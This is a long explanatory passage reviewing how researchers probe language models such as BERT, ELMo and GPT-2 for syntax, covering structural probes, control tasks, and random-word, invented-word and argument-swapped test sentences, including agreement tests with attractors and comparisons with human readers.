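# Controlling for word identity when probing language models for syntax: invented words, random words and swapped arguments

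## What a probe measures and how word identity can mislead it

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model contains. A researcher takes a model trained to predict text, leaves it unchanged, and trains a much smaller classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Each probe is trained for one task, such as telling nouns from verbs or picking out the subject of a clause. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the model's internal numbers encode the property it was trained to identify.

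That conclusion is less secure for syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences, because words often indicate the grammar around them. For example, chefs chop things and onions get chopped, so a probe that uses only the words can name the subject of most sentences without any information about sentence structure. Such a clue is called a lexical confound. To remove it, researchers have tested models and probes on sentences with invented words, with random real words, or with the subject and object swapped.

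### Activations and embeddings

A language model starts by looking up each word in a table and fetching a list of numbers, a vector. It then recomputes these vectors again and again. Each round is a layer, and the numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. BERT-large, a model that turns up constantly in this literature, has 24 layers and produces 1,024 numbers per word in each. (Models really work on pieces of words. Where a word falls into several pieces, researchers usually average them.)

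The vector from the table is the word's static embedding, so "bank" gets the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan". From the first layer on, the model mixes in information from the surrounding words, and the vectors for the two uses of "bank" become different. These later vectors are contextual embeddings. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the best-known syntactic probe, describes a static embedding as a function of the word and a contextual embedding as a function of the whole text.

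How much of the surrounding text a word's vector can reflect depends on the model. BERT, a masked model, uses the context on both sides of a word, while GPT-2, an autoregressive model, uses only the context before it. In "The chef chopped the onion", GPT-2's vector for "chef" therefore cannot draw on "chopped the onion".

### Training and scoring a probe

A part-of-speech probe is about the simplest kind of probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained theirs on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical annotation. They fed each sentence through ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and kept the activations. Each word gave one training example, which paired the word's activation vector with its correct tag out of 45.

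A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant for each tag, and converts the results into 45 probabilities. Training changes the matrix and the constants but not the language model. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a larger probe with one or more hidden layers, so it can learn more complicated relations and store more information. The score for both is accuracy on sentences not used to train the probe. Researchers often train a separate probe for each layer of the model and compare the scores to see where a property is easiest to read.

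### Dependency trees and the structural probe

Tags describe single words, but syntax is mostly about relations between words. These relations are often written as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef chopped the onion", "chef" and "onion" both depend on "chopped", and each article depends on its noun. "Chopped" is the root because it depends on no other word. A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with such trees.

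The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, and it can differ greatly from their distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". There "chef" is one link from "was" despite the five words between them, while "store", the word just before "was", is four links from it.

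Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the geometry of the activations. Their structural probe consists of a single matrix B. Write hᵢ for the vector of word i and d(i, j) for the distance between words i and j in the tree. The hypothesis is that some B exists for which, in every sentence,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

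The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B, and adds up the squares of its entries. That sum should be close to the number of links. The activations have to carry much besides syntax, and B can pick out the directions relevant to syntax and ignore the rest.

The chef sentence is small enough to do by hand. It has five words and four links. Give each link its own axis, and let a word take one step along the axis of every link that lies between it and the root. A perfect B would then place the words like this:

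| Word | Position after multiplying by B | Links from the root |
|---|---|---|
| chopped | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| onion | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The (chef) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| the (onion) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |

"Chef" minus "onion" is (1, −1, 0, 0). The squares add up to 2, and the tree has two links between the words, by way of "chopped". The first article minus "onion" is (1, −1, 1, 0), which gives 3, and the two articles differ by (1, −1, 1, −1), which gives 4. The squared distance equals the number of links for every pair. The construction also shows why the formula uses a square, since the plain distance between "chef" and "onion" would be 1.41. Hewitt and Manning say only that squares worked better in practice.

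Real activations never fit this well. Training therefore looks for the B that makes the average gap between prediction and tree as small as possible:

minimise over B: Σ over sentences of (1/n²) · Σ over word pairs of | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence, and dividing by n² keeps long sentences from outweighing short ones. If B gives "chef" and "onion" a distance of 2.6 and their distance in the tree is 2, that pair adds 0.6 to the error.

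To recover a tree from the predicted distances, one connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance (the minimum spanning tree). The unlabeled undirected attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of these links that also appear in the annotated tree. It ignores the kind of relation and which of the two linked words depends on the other. A probe that used no syntax and linked each word to the next would still get "The–chef", "chef–chopped" and "the–onion" right in the chef sentence. Only "chopped–the" would be wrong, so its UUAS would be 75%.

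On real newspaper sentences, the left-to-right chain scored 48.9%. Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 82.5% on layer 15 of BERT-large, 79.8% on layer 7 of the smaller BERT-base, and 77.0% on the first layer of ELMo. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 output dimensions, so the probe needs only a fairly small part of the vector space. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the geometry of these models implicitly encodes whole syntax trees.

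Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. It recovered links between words far better than distances between the raw activations did, but it was biased toward linking words that are closer together in the sentence.

### Ninety nouns in a hundred

None of those scores show what information the probe uses. Suppose a test set has 100 nouns, each the subject or object of its clause, and 90 are prototypical arguments, meaning they have the role their meaning suggests, with cooks, lawyers and dogs as subjects and vegetables and documents as objects. A rule that labels people and animals as subjects and things as objects would score 90% without using the rest of the sentence.

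A second probe that uses only sentence structure, but mislabels one in ten nouns in both expected and unexpected roles, would also score 90%. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish it from the meaning rule. But on the ten nouns in unexpected roles, the meaning rule gets none right and the structural probe gets nine.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, point out that most natural clauses are prototypical, meaning that the words themselves suggest which noun is the subject. They cite an experiment in which English and Russian speakers could identify the subject of a simple clause from its words without seeing their order. Probes for whole syntax trees have the same problem. A probe that has learned which words tend to go together can place many links correctly, and Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in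 *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argue on these grounds that the probing literature had confused syntax with meaning.

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of Transformer models (the family that includes BERT, GPT-2 and their successors). Of the 147 articles that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may have raised that figure. They also found that probing studies use natural text, in which word clues and structure agree, more often than controlled sentences.

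They compare probing studies with tests of what models output, and the comparison is a reason to be wary of the 85%. Some constructions turn out much harder than others in the output tests, but probing studies report success at about the same rate for all of them. One would expect this if a successful probe were weak evidence of how well the model handles the construction.

The number of studies probing BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after a widely read critique of the method. The evidence is also narrow, because 30% of all results in the review concern BERT itself and 69% of the articles tested only English.

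### The static baseline

The oldest safeguard is to train the same probe on static embeddings as well. A static embedding represents a word without its neighbours, so the probe's accuracy on these embeddings comes from word identity. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence that the model represents more than word identity. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) made this comparison across a range of tasks and found that contextual models represent syntax strongly but improve only slightly over the static baseline on semantic tasks.

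The structural probe scored 82.5% on BERT but only 26.8% on ELMo's static embeddings, well below even the left-to-right chain. Static embeddings are a very low bar, though, because they don't record where a word stands in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning also tried two cruder ways of adding context. The score rose to 51.7% when they gave each word a weighted average of all the static embeddings in its sentence, with nearby words counting for more, and to 59.8% when they ran the static embeddings through a network with random, untrained weights. Neither method has learned any grammar. Some trace of a word's neighbours in its vector is therefore enough to close more than half of the gap between 26.8% and 82.5%, and 59.8% is the fairer comparison for BERT.

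Other baselines shrink the margin in other ways. Maudslay and Cotterell used each model's layer 0, which holds the word and its position. They also used fastText, a set of static embeddings that takes account of spelling, with positions added. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared fastText with a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and measured how much uncertainty about the right answer each one removed. For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages. For the type of dependency relation, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, by 12% of the total uncertainty in English and by less in every other language. In English, fastText reduced the uncertainty from 4.48 bits to 1.00 and BERT reduced it to 0.45, so most of the information a probe needs for this task comes with the two words.

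Even a wide margin over the static baseline doesn't show that contextual embeddings encode syntax. A contextual embedding of "onion" may contain the information that "chef" and "chopped" occur nearby, which is enough to guess who chopped what without any syntax. The static embedding lacks this information, so the baseline controls for the identity of the word itself but not for the words around it.

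### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang addressed a different concern, that a probe with enough capacity and training data could itself memorise which tag goes with which word. To measure this, they designed control tasks, in which every word type (every distinct word, however often it occurs) gets a random label and keeps it in all contexts. "Chef" might get tag 17 and "onion" tag 4. For dependency links, they randomly chose whether each word type attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. No model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

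Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The main results, for probes with default settings on ELMo's first layer, were these:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

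On parts of speech, the linear probe and the MLP score about the same in the first column, but the MLP can memorise nearly anything. On dependency links, the MLP did better with the random labels than with the real ones. Smaller probes helped. An MLP with ten hidden units had a selectivity of 16.6 on parts of speech and still scored 97.2. Dropout, the usual remedy, switches off random parts of the input during training. It raised the selectivity of the bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, to 16.7, but hardly raised that of the MLPs.

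Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6% accuracy), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a feature, and that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer because that layer is closer to the words.

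Pimentel and colleagues rejected much of this. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the linguistic property. Any probe gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue for always using the best probe available, however large. On this view there is no difference between extracting a property and learning the task. They also object to the control tasks themselves. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, and probes score higher on selectivity if they are bad at lookup. Pimentel and colleagues argue that memorisation shouldn't be penalised, because learning a language consists partly of memorising words.

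Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their position. If every sentence gets its own distinct activations, as is practically certain, then the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and measuring that information reveals nothing about the model. The remaining question is how easily the information can be extracted, which they say nobody had precisely defined. The size of the probe matters to that question, so much of Hewitt and Liang's argument still holds.

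Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a result that is harder to dismiss. In *Probing via Prompting*, they ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. With an MLP probe, control accuracy fell from 69.58% on GPT-2 to 45.71% on the random copy. It should have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. So selectivity depends partly on the activations, in particular on how easily a probe can recover a word's identity from them.

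Selectivity has a plainer limit in the study of syntax, because it shows whether a probe can store an arbitrary list, and the clues in real words are not arbitrary. If the activations for the 100 nouns have one direction that separates people and animals from things, a linear probe needs only that direction to score 90%. If every noun is given a random role instead, so small a probe will score near 50%. Its selectivity is about 40 points, which looks excellent, even though the probe detects whether a noun is animate and not whether it is the subject. Restricting the probe stops it from building its own word list but does not remove the word clues already in the activations.

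### One sentence, three designs

What does remove them, or at least makes them useless, is a change to the sentence. Researchers have three main ways to do it, and "The chef chopped the onion" can go through all of them:

| Design | Result | What the words now suggest about the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce-word sentence | The prunk smeaved the glorb. | Nothing, beyond what the endings and function words give away |
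| Random-word sentence | The carpet forgave the ladder. | Something arbitrary, right or wrong by luck |
| Argument-swapped sentence | The onion chopped the chef. | The wrong answer |

All four sentences have the same tree. The designs replace or move only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and leave function words such as "the" and "of" in place. Nonce-word sentences are also called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. The idea for random-word sentences comes from Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. The swap comes from Papadimitriou and colleagues, who object that the other two designs produce sentences whose words would hardly ever occur together in normal text.

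Papers use the word "nonce" in two senses that are easy to confuse. For Papadimitriou and colleagues, nonce words are invented words. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), nonce sentences consist of real words that do not belong together. *A systematic comparison of methods for low-resource dependency parsing* (2019) also uses the second sense, and its method turns "He borrowed a book from the library" into "He wore a umbrella from the library".

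The details of that recipe also matter. It replaces a word only with another that has the same part of speech, inflection and dependency label, so a subject can be replaced only by nouns that the treebank also uses as subjects. Those nouns refer to people more often than to vegetables, so the new word still provides some of the clue that the replacement should remove.

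## Replacing content words with random real words: the agreement tests of 2018 and 2022

The best-known tests with random real words check whether a language model prefers the grammatical form when it predicts a word, without using a probe. Later probing work adopted their method of making sentences. For example, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used a version of it in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* to check that their probes were detecting syntax and not meaning. The original tests used recurrent networks from 2018 and BERT, which came out the same year, so their scores are now only of historical interest, but researchers still build sentences this way.

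### Chomsky's two sentences

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, yet English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They read it aloud like any other sentence and remember it easily, but they read the second like a list of unrelated words.

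From this pair Chomsky argued that a sentence can be grammatical without being statistically likely. Presumably nobody had ever said either sentence, so any statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English. This is true only of a model that gives zero probability to whatever it hasn't seen. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, tried a model that is hardly more complicated. It predicts each word from the previous one by way of 16 word classes, which it works out for itself from newspaper text:

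P(next word | previous word) = Σ over classes c of P(next word | c) · P(c | previous word)

Two words that never occurred together can still get a reasonable probability if the first word usually comes before words of the second word's class. Pereira's model rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) calls Chomsky's claim that the two are equally remote from English clearly false as it stands. But on Hao's reading, Chomsky was really objecting to theories of learning with no account of how people generalise beyond the sentences they have heard, and every language model includes some such account.

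Pereira's result also means that the reversed sentence is too easy a test, because a model with 16 classes and a memory of one word can pass it. A harder test would compare two meaningless sentences that differ in a single point of grammar.

### Number agreement and attractors

Number agreement provides that single point. An English verb in the present tense has one form for a singular subject and another for a plural one, as in "the girl thinks" and "the girls think". The verb agrees with its subject however far apart they are. In "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", the verb agrees with "girl", even though the plural noun "friends" comes right before it.

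An attractor is a noun that comes between a subject and its verb and differs from the subject in number. People make mistakes with attractors too, such as "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low". Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor between them and only 0.25% have three or more. Researchers look for sentences with attractors because a model that matched every verb to the nearest noun before it would be right about 95% of the time on ordinary text.

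Even in those sentences, a model can sometimes use word meanings to choose the correct verb. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark". The nearest noun is singular, but a model can still choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The lexical confound that affects probes therefore also affects tests of a model's predictions. The remedy is to replace the content words with random real words. Linzen's example is "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy", to be continued with "bark" or "barks". Ideas, lamps and economies are equally unlikely to bark, so only the grammar favours "bark".

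### The recipe

Gulordava and colleagues searched treebanks in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian for constructions in which two linked words always agree in number, with at least three other words between them. They kept only constructions with at least ten singular and ten plural examples. Russian, which has rich inflection, yielded 21 constructions and English only two. In one English construction, a verb agrees with its subject across an embedded clause. In the other, two verbs joined by a word such as "and" share a subject, so the second has to match the first.

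Gulordava and colleagues then replaced every content word with a random one from the same treebank. The new word had to have the same part of speech and morphological features, so only a plural noun could replace a plural noun. Function words and punctuation stayed the same. Many English forms are ambiguous ("walks" is a plural noun or a singular verb), and inserting one could change the sentence's structure. They therefore excluded any form that appeared in the treebank as a different part of speech more than 10% of the time. They made nine random-word versions of each sentence.

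One original sentence begins "It presents the case for marriage equality and states", and a random-word version of it begins "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model is given everything before "finds", and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "finds" and "find" as the next word. It is correct if "finds" has the higher probability, even if both probabilities are tiny, and guessing would score 50%. In the random-word sentences, neither form was ever the most probable next word, since the models gave higher probabilities to common words that would have made better sense.

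The example also shows a weakness of the recipe. "Stay" doesn't normally take an object, so "It stays the shuttle" is ungrammatical as well as meaningless. Gulordava and colleagues acknowledge that matching inflections doesn't guarantee that a verb gets the arguments it requires, and *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* reports that raters judged most of a sample of these sentences ungrammatical. If a model does worse on such sentences, the cause could be the missing meaning or the damaged grammar.

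It is also uncertain how much meaning random replacement removes. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had people rate sentences from five collections of semantically deviant text. The raters found most sentences no worse than odd and only a few nonsensical, and many strange sentences can make sense in a suitable context.

### Scores in four languages

The main model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running record of it. Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text in each language, with no special training in agreement, and averaged the results of the five best.

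They compared these with three simpler models. The first always picks whichever verb form is more frequent. The second counts sequences of up to five words. The third is an LSTM that sees only the last four words, so it can learn general patterns but can't follow a long dependency. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on original sentences and then on random-word sentences:

| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
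|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| Five-word counts | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM, last four words | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM, whole sentence so far | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |

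When the words were random, the full LSTM's accuracy fell by about seven points in Italian, English and Russian, and by about 14 in Hebrew. It was still far more accurate than the two counting models. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that such networks build abstract grammatical representations and don't just store patterns of words.

The third row weakens that conclusion somewhat. With random words, an LSTM limited to a four-word window scored within about three points of the full LSTM in both Russian and Hebrew. Many of the dependencies were short enough for the agreeing word to fall inside the window. In others, a nearer word indicated the number. One Italian example, translated as "a useless but at least festive and youthful movie", has three adjectives that all agree with the noun, so a model can copy the number of the second adjective to the third without finding the first.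 Random replacement preserves inflection, so it also preserves this kind of clue.

The full LSTM had its largest advantage over the four-word version in English, at 16 points, but the English test rests on only 41 original sentences. Random words lowered the full LSTM's English accuracy by seven points on average, but the effect differed between the two constructions tested. When a verb had to agree with its subject across an embedded clause, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When a verb had to match an earlier verb, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues trace the low score on the original sentences in the second construction to cases such as "if you have any questions or need", where the model can mistake "need" for a noun. The replacement procedure made that construction easier because it avoids ambiguous forms.

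### Italian readers

For Italian, Gulordava and colleagues also gave the whole test to people recruited online. Participants saw each sentence up to the missing word and chose between the singular and plural forms. Half of the items were fillers of other kinds, meant to hide the test's purpose. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than 20% of the unambiguous fillers wrong. Each item had 9.5 answers on average.

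People scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the random-word ones, a drop of 6.1 points. The LSTM scored 92.1% and 85.5%, a drop of 6.6 points, and was within three points of people on both sets.

The same sentences also tended to be hard for both the participants and the model. One random-word item translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", where "pedestrian" should agree with "orchard". Both preferred to attach it to "rules". Meaning doesn't favor "orchard" here, because "pedestrian" describes an orchard no better than it describes rules. Accuracy also fell for both as the number of attractors grew, and it fell more steeply with random words.

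It is better to compare a model's score with human scores than with 100%. Native speakers of Italian have learned Italian agreement, and they still do worse when the content words are random. A small drop on random-word sentences is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks syntax.

### BERT, one construction at a time

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested BERT on the English random-word sentences. BERT reads in both directions, so Goldberg showed it the whole sentence with the verb hidden and compared the scores it gave the two verb forms. The base version got 83% right and the larger version 80%, against 74.1% for the LSTM. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because BERT had more training text and saw the words after the verb, and Goldberg left out items with verbs outside its vocabulary. Goldberg took the results as a sign of real syntactic generalisation.

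Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, asked whether the good average held for each construction. They took nine sentence templates that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen had designed in 2018 and filled them with random words from a list of 2,636 nouns and 444 verbs, each in a singular and a plural form. Any noun between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in number. The random-word set had 10,000 sentences per template, half singular and half plural. For comparison, Lasri and colleagues used Marvin and Linzen's meaningful sentences and a set of matching sentences from Wikipedia, which BERT had seen in training.

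BERT did well on the meaningful sentences in every template. On the random-word sentences, the templates came apart. In the table, italics mark the verb that BERT had to predict, and the examples are the meaningful ones:

| Template | Example | BERT with random words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The boy *laughs* | Little loss |
| Two verbs joined by "and" | The boy smiles and *laughs* | Little loss |
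| Inside an object relative clause, with or without "that" (two templates) | The mouse that the cats *chase* runs | Little loss |
| Inside a clause that is the object of a verb | The boy knows the girls *play* | Clear loss |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The plate near the glasses *breaks* | Near chance |
| Across a subject relative clause | The cat that chases the mice *runs* | Near chance |
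| Across an object relative clause, with or without "that" (two templates) | The mouse that the cats chase *runs* | Near chance |

A single attractor reduced BERT's accuracy to about chance. The drop on "The boy knows the girls play" has a different explanation, since that template has no attractor. Lasri and colleagues suspected that BERT mistook the second noun for the object of the first verb, as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons". When they added "that" after the first verb, or used only verbs such as "believe" and "think", BERT did well again.

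In the four templates with attractors, BERT would score zero if it always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. With a score near 50%, the subject must still have had some influence on the prediction, though too little to outweigh the attractor reliably.

The paper prints one randomly picked sentence for each template, and the sentences for the two templates with object relative clauses both contain mistakes, which is a reason for some caution about those results. "The bombings that the tune picks flows" has "flows" marked as correct, though "bombings" needs "flow", and "The decrees the cage examine happen" has a plural verb after "cage". If the program that generated the test sentences made these mistakes, similar errors would have pushed the scores on those two templates toward chance. The printed examples for the other two templates with attractors have no such errors, and BERT failed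 on those templates as well.

### What the average had hidden

Of the 383 sentence pairs in Goldberg's version of the English random-word test, 311 had no attractor, 63 had one and nine had two. The average score therefore mostly reflects the easy cases, those without attractors. BERT-base scored 84% on these. If it had guessed at random on the other 72 pairs, its overall score would have fallen only from 83% to about 78%.

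That isn't quite the whole explanation, because BERT-base scored 81% on the 63 pairs with one attractor, far better than in the templates of Lasri and colleagues. This is a small sample, and with nine versions of each original, the pairs may come from as few as seven different sentences. The kind of construction probably matters as well. Two fifths of the original English sentences have a verb that must match another verb, and BERT also had little trouble with joined verbs in the 2022 templates. Goldberg's sentences were also longer, and some may have held useful clues after the verb. The 2022 templates mostly stop at the verb and contain very little besides the subject and the attractor.

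### Replacing one word at a time

To find out which words BERT had been relying on, Lasri and colleagues went back to the natural sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word at a time with a random word of the same part of speech and number. They repeated each replacement ten times with different words.

In templates without an attractor, no single replacement lowered accuracy much. In templates with one, replacing the verb to be predicted or words close to it could lower accuracy a lot. Replacing the attractor or the subject, which is further from the verb, made little difference. In a sentence like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", replacing "chase" would thus lower BERT's accuracy more than replacing "mouse".

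A speaker who applied the agreement rule would choose "runs" whichever singular noun replaced "mouse", since only the noun's number matters. But replacing "chase" shouldn't change the speaker's choice either, because it belongs to the relative clause and doesn't determine the form of "runs". Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT relied partly on familiar sequences of words around the verb, some of which it may have memorised. Consistent with this, BERT often scored higher on the Wikipedia sentences than on Marvin and Linzen's sentences, which were equally meaningful but new to BERT.

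They do not claim that BERT had no grammar. Some linguists hold that human grammar is itself a collection of constructions, many tied to particular words, and BERT's behaviour would be compatible with such a grammar.

### The same templates with human readers

Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) tested such sentences on people in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*. They used the same nine templates, with 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless items for each, 540 in all. They removed rare words, kept transitive and intransitive verbs apart so that each would fit its template, and threw out random sentences that happened to make sense. They recruited 300 native speakers of American English and kept data from 270. Participants saw both versions of a sentence, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings", and picked the better one.

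People did worse on the meaningless items in every template except the simplest, and their accuracy tended to drop most where there was an attractor. This contradicts the textbook view that agreement is independent of meaning. The templates that were hard for people were generally also hard for BERT. Across templates, BERT's accuracy accounted for 61% of the variation in people's accuracy on meaningful sentences and 65% on meaningless ones.

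But BERT's accuracy varied much more than people's from template to template, and attractors generally lowered it more. People had more trouble than BERT with a verb inside a relative clause, such as "chase" in "The mouse that the cats chase runs". The sentence is hard to follow, but the subject of "chase" is right next to it, so a model that relies on neighbouring words can get the verb right.

The 2018 comparison found that the network and the Italian readers performed almost equally well, while the 2022 comparison found a gap between BERT and people. These results don't conflict, because the two comparisons used different models, languages and constructions. In the 2022 experiment, people and BERT also had different tasks, since people could compare two complete sentences while BERT had to fill in a hidden verb.

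### Later models and the move to probes

Research on agreement has since moved to other models. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) leaves out LSTMs because comparing them with recent large models might not be meaningful. Attractors still affect the recent models, even in sentences that make sense. After a singular subject, a plural attractor made an ungrammatical plural verb 2.4 bits less surprising, so the models gave it about five times the probability. In grammatical sentences there was no evidence of an overall effect. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses 700 sentence pairs for each number of attractors from zero to three, so that the rare, hard cases count as much in the average as the easy ones.

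Arps and colleagues adapted the replacement method to probing and made its matching rules stricter. A new word had to match the old one in part of speech, in its link to the word it depends on, and in its links to the words that depend on it. That should prevent errors like "stays the shuttle". But they also loosened the method by replacing function words as well as content words. "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group", which is hard to accept as grammatical.

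Their probes still performed well on such text with all four models they tested, including BERT. They chose real words because nearly all of them appear in a model's training data, and the model has learned how they are used in sentences. A year earlier, Maudslay and Cotterell had instead used words that were not in the models' training data.

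## Replacing content words with invented words: the Jabberwocky test of dependency probes

Random real words can break the grammar of a sentence, as in "It stays the shuttle", and add arbitrary clues. Invented words avoid most of this, because nobody knows what "smeave" means or whether it takes an object. Maudslay and Cotterell used them to test two dependency probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training. They trained the probes on ordinary English and scored them on sentences full of words like "povicated". The probes did worse on all three models, in some cases much worse, but it is harder to tell how much of the drop is due to the models themselves.

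### The charge against probing

They complained that research on syntactic probes had confused syntax with meaning. Researchers who test a model's predictions had often used sentences like Chomsky's to separate the two, but those who train probes had mostly scored them on ordinary text, as one would score a parser (a program that works out the syntax of sentences). That test suits a parser, because its users want correct trees for real text and don't care whether the program found them through grammar or through the fact that chefs chop things. But the difference matters in a probing paper, which makes a claim about what BERT has learned.

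Maudslay and Cotterell say that no probing study had rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax. They also quote later papers that cite probing results as proof that it does, with more confidence than the original researchers expressed.

The argument depends on defining syntax as separate from meaning. Maudslay and Cotterell take this definition from generative linguistics, the school Chomsky founded. Linguists who think that much of grammar is tied to particular words would separate syntax from meaning less sharply.

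### Making a Jabberwocky treebank

The invented words come from the ARC Nonword Database, a resource for psychologists. Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart built it from a model of the sounds and spellings that English allows in one-syllable words (*358,534 Nonwords*, 2002). Such a model permits "prunk" but not "pnurk". Gaurav Kharkwal had filtered the list for a 2014 thesis on how people process new words, and checked by hand that the remaining words looked plausible.

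Maudslay and Cotterell took words from that selection and added regular endings, which gave them 1,361 word types. Many of these can be more than one part of speech. For example, "prunks" could be a plural noun or a verb like "runs". The total is 2,377 if each part of speech and inflection of a word is counted separately.

They then went through the test sentences of the English Web Treebank (EWT), part of the Universal Dependencies collection. They replaced a word at random whenever they had an invented one with the same fine-grained part of speech, which includes inflection. Their list of replaceable forms covers:

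- singular and plural nouns
- verbs in the infinitive, the present tense and the "-ing" form
- adjectives and adverbs, plain, comparative or superlative

Everything else stayed unchanged, including articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, punctuation and any content word that had no matching invented word. The annotated tree also stayed the same.

In Maudslay and Cotterell's example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" becomes "I povicated your briticists very much". This doesn't quite fit their description. "Enjoyed" is in the past tense, which is missing from the list. "Povicate" and "briticist" have three syllables each, though the database has only one-syllable words. "Very" and "much" were not replaced, even though they are adverbs. It is therefore somewhat unclear which words were replaced in the test set, and the paper doesn't report what share of the words they made up.

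More recent test sets use more carefully chosen invented words. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used Wuggy, a program that makes each invented word match the original in length, letter patterns and sound patterns.

The method closely follows one that Kasai and Frank used on a parser in *Jabberwocky Parsing* (2019). They compared random real words with blanks, which gave the parser a word's part of speech and inflection but not its identity. The parser found direct objects better with blanks than with random words, with F1 scores (which account for both missed objects and false alarms) of 86.7 and 80.3. The gap was much wider for indirect objects, at 62.5 against 28.6. Kasai and Frank attributed this to random verbs that can't take an object.

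*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* lists the Jabberwocky corpus among those that don't control which arguments a verb takes. This objection is weak because an invented verb has no established argument pattern to violate. The paper's other objection, that the corpus covers only English, is fair.

### Two probes and two ways to score them

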